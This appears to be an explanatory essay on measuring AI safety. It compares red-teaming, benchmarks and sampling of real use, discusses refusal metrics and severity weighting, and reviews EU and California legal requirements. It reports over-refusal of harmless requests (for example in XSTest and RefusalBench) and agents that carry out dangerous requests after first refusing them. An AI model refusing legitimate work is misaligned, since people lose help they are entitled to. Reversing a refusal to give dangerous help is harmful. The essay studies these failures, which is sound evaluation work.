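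In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer and other researchers found that activities called red-teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who took part and with what resources, and what companies did with the findings. They warned that treating red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on security theatre. A successful attack does not show how common the failure is or whether a rival model is better.

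Sampling real use measures harm where it happens and weights each kind of request by how often people make it. Models also seem to identify replayed conversations as tests less often than artificial ones. But Bean and colleagues found that under 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and Yu and colleagues recommend drawing test material from genuine conversations.

The main drawbacks of sampling real use are that it begins only after release and that a random sample may contain no serious attacker. The companies also hold the data, and privacy limits what they can share, so outsiders usually cannot check the result.

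For a developer who can use only one of the three methods, the harm a single failure could do seems the best guide. If one bad answer could help someone kill many people, red-teaming should come first, even though it doesn't give a reliable failure rate. For a recipe assistant, a sample of real conversations would be more useful. A standard benchmark makes most sense for frequent decisions between similar models, as long as it still distinguishes them.

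### Refusal as a target

Many harm benchmarks count refusals, which are easy to recognise, but a model can raise its score by refusing harmless requests as well. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without that prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 16%. A small model from Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

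Studies disagree about whether models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that they do, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such relation among 72 models (−0.10). The difference most likely comes from the choice of harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* used borderline questions, which a cautious model may easily mistake for harmful ones, whereas an ordinary instruction to a care robot is probably much easier to recognise as safe.

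A refusal rate also does not show whether a model refuses the right requests. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stayed the same but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The researchers call this last group "dual-use", because the work could serve either medicine or a weapon. They then calculated Youden's *J*,

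*J* = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused.

A model that refuses every request or none has a *J* of 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, although six other models refused more often overall. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all requests. Since the three groups of requests are equal in size, it must have refused at least 84% of the benign ones, so its *J* was at most about 0.16.

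*J* counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, even though these requests describe legitimate research and a biologist working on an antidote would call many of the refusals mistakes. Fifteen additional requests with an explicitly harmful aim are better evidence of safety. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 each refused them in all 75 tries, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only once in 75. Kimi and Grok look equally safe on these requests, but unlike Grok, Kimi also refused a lot of harmless work.

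A model may also carry out a request it first refused. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, measured how often this happened with dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.6 did it after 8% of its refusals, and Mistral Large 3 after 60%. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused at first in 57% of the adversarial cases but later complied in more than a quarter of those, so its refusal lasted in fewer than 43% of all adversarial cases.

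In ordinary use, most of a model's refusals can be mistakes even if it rarely refuses harmless requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it refuses about one harmful request and ten harmless ones. About 91% of its refusals are mistakes, although it would score 99% on a test containing only harmful requests.

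Judging the answer itself avoids part of the problem. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained models on the product of two scores between 0 and 1,

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal gets little, and a refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative gets more. The team compared this method with training on refusals, keeping the rest of the training the same. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. A benchmark that counts every answer except a refusal as a failure would have penalised some of the general but safe answers that this method encourages.

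### Severity and exposure

A pass rate counts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas equally. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade each unsafe answer on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. On prompts about biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from OpenAI's older o3 model were in the top two levels, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so comparing only failure rates would have understated the improvement.

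Severity can also reverse a ranking, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor failures | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Severe failures | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All failures | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Weighted total if a minor failure counts a tenth as much as a severe one | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Weighted total if it counts half as much | 1.10 | 0.70 |

Model B fails half as often, but it is the worse model if a minor failure counts for less than a sixth of a severe one. No experiment can determine that weight, so evaluators should publish the failure rate at each severity level and let readers apply their own weights. An evaluator who needs a single number should at least justify the weights used. Yu and colleagues' survey found a justification for the severity levels in only 14 of 210 benchmarks.

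The likelihood of harm also depends on how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues propose a rough correction:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of chatbot conversations to estimate how common each category is. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones. The estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a much larger difference than one would expect from the refusal rates. The formula assumes that every request the model does not refuse leads to harm, and that the model treats real requests like benchmark requests. GPT-5.4's results make the second assumption doubtful, because the ratio of its failure rate on hard prompts to its failure rate in use varied twentyfold across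 categories.

Weighting harm by exposure can also produce a measure that reflects a model's popularity more than its safety. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 had the same rate of inadequate answers (12.5%), but the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of use and Claude had 3%. Such an estimate would help a health agency decide which company to approach first, but it would not help a parent choose between the two chatbots.

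### Three claims about one model

Suppose a developer wants to claim that ordinary users seldom see toxic text, that a determined attacker cannot get dangerous help from the model, and that the new version is safer than the last. Each claim needs to be reworded and needs its own test. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Toxic text | Dangerous help | New version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim to test | Fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is toxic | Fewer than 14% of skilled teams get dangerous help within 40 hours | The new version gives fewer unsafe answers and refuses no more harmless requests |
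| Population | Recent conversations, drawn at random | Dangerous tasks that specialists have listed, and teams as able as the likely criminals | The same requests for both versions, including some unpublished ones |
| Attacker's budget | None | 40 hours per team, with any published attack or software | None for the fixed requests, and equal hours per version for live teams |
| Success criterion | Rude, hateful or threatening text that the user did not ask for | Help that brings a novice materially closer to causing the harm, judged over the whole conversation | Unsafe answers at each level of severity |
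| Scorer | A classifier with stored weights selects answers, and people decide | Two specialists who do not know which model they are judging | One unchanged judge, with error rates measured on both versions |
| Sample size | 300,000 answers | 20 independent teams | About 2,350 shared requests, plus live teams |
| Check on the proxy | Compare the forecast with the rate after release | Confirm that the teams can break a model known to be unsafe | Check that past changes in this score matched changes under attack |

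The toxicity claim needs a number in place of "seldom". At a rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who reads 1,000 answers a year has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one toxic answer, which may already be too often. Finding no toxic answers in a sample of 30,000 would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But a good model will still produce a few. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 300,000 would contain 30 toxic answers on average, so finding 20 or fewer would support the claim that the rate is lower. A model whose true rate is half that would pass this test about 92% of the time.

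People can't read all 300,000 answers, so a classifier has to select the suspicious ones. If it catches only 80% of toxic answers, the developer should lower the pass mark from 20 confirmed cases to 15. The 80% figure is the weakest part of the argument because the new model produces too few toxic answers to test the classifier on. The developer will probably have to estimate the figure from older models' text.

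A single confirmed success disproves the claim that an attacker "cannot" succeed, but no experiment can establish it. If 20 independent teams all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of such teams that would succeed is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 teams, all failing. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends setting the number of attempts in advance, which stops a developer from ending a campaign while the result still looks good. The specialists' opinion of what would help a novice is only a proxy for the help a novice would actually get. The best check is an uplift study, which compares how well novices do a harmless but similar task with and without the model.

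When comparing versions, suppose that unsafe answers fall from 5% to 4% because the new version corrects failures on 2% of requests and introduces new ones on 1%. Testing both versions on the same 2,350 or so requests would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The developer would need about 6,700 requests per version if each version received different ones. Comparisons based on live attacks are far less precise. If 18 of 20 teams break the old version and 12 of 20 break the new one, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Recording how long each team needed would give more information from the same 40 campaigns.

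A developer should not call a model "safer" based on an average over different harms. If toxic text becomes rarer while dangerous help becomes easier to get, the developer should report both changes without claiming that the model is safer overall.

### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of test for the most capable general-purpose models. *Article 55*, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which the act defines as large-scale effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July, so the original text should be read together with the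 amendments.

A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, but companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers would begin on August 2, 2026, according to the same overview. The site also reports that the chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

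The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes several requirements that would help support a claim about attackers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must match their testing to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that they must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* adds that evaluations must be reproducible and inform decisions about which risks are acceptable.

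Article 55 sets no attack budget, sample size or maximum success rate. It does not define a successful attack or specify whether replaying recorded attacks counts as adversarial testing. Its requirements for "standardised" and "state of the art" testing also conflict somewhat, because attacks become less effective once developers know them. A fixed procedure for generating new attacks would meet both requirements better than a fixed list. The claim about toxic text probably falls outside Article 55 unless the problem is widespread enough to count as a systemic risk.

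As signed in September 2025, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The state was still working out the details in September 2026, when Stanford HAI published recommendations on how to implement the law.

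SB 53 does not require a particular benchmark or red-team exercise, and it lets developers choose their own thresholds. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer who announces that attackers "cannot" get help with a weapon, based on 20 failed attempts, would therefore risk violating the law as well as being wrong.
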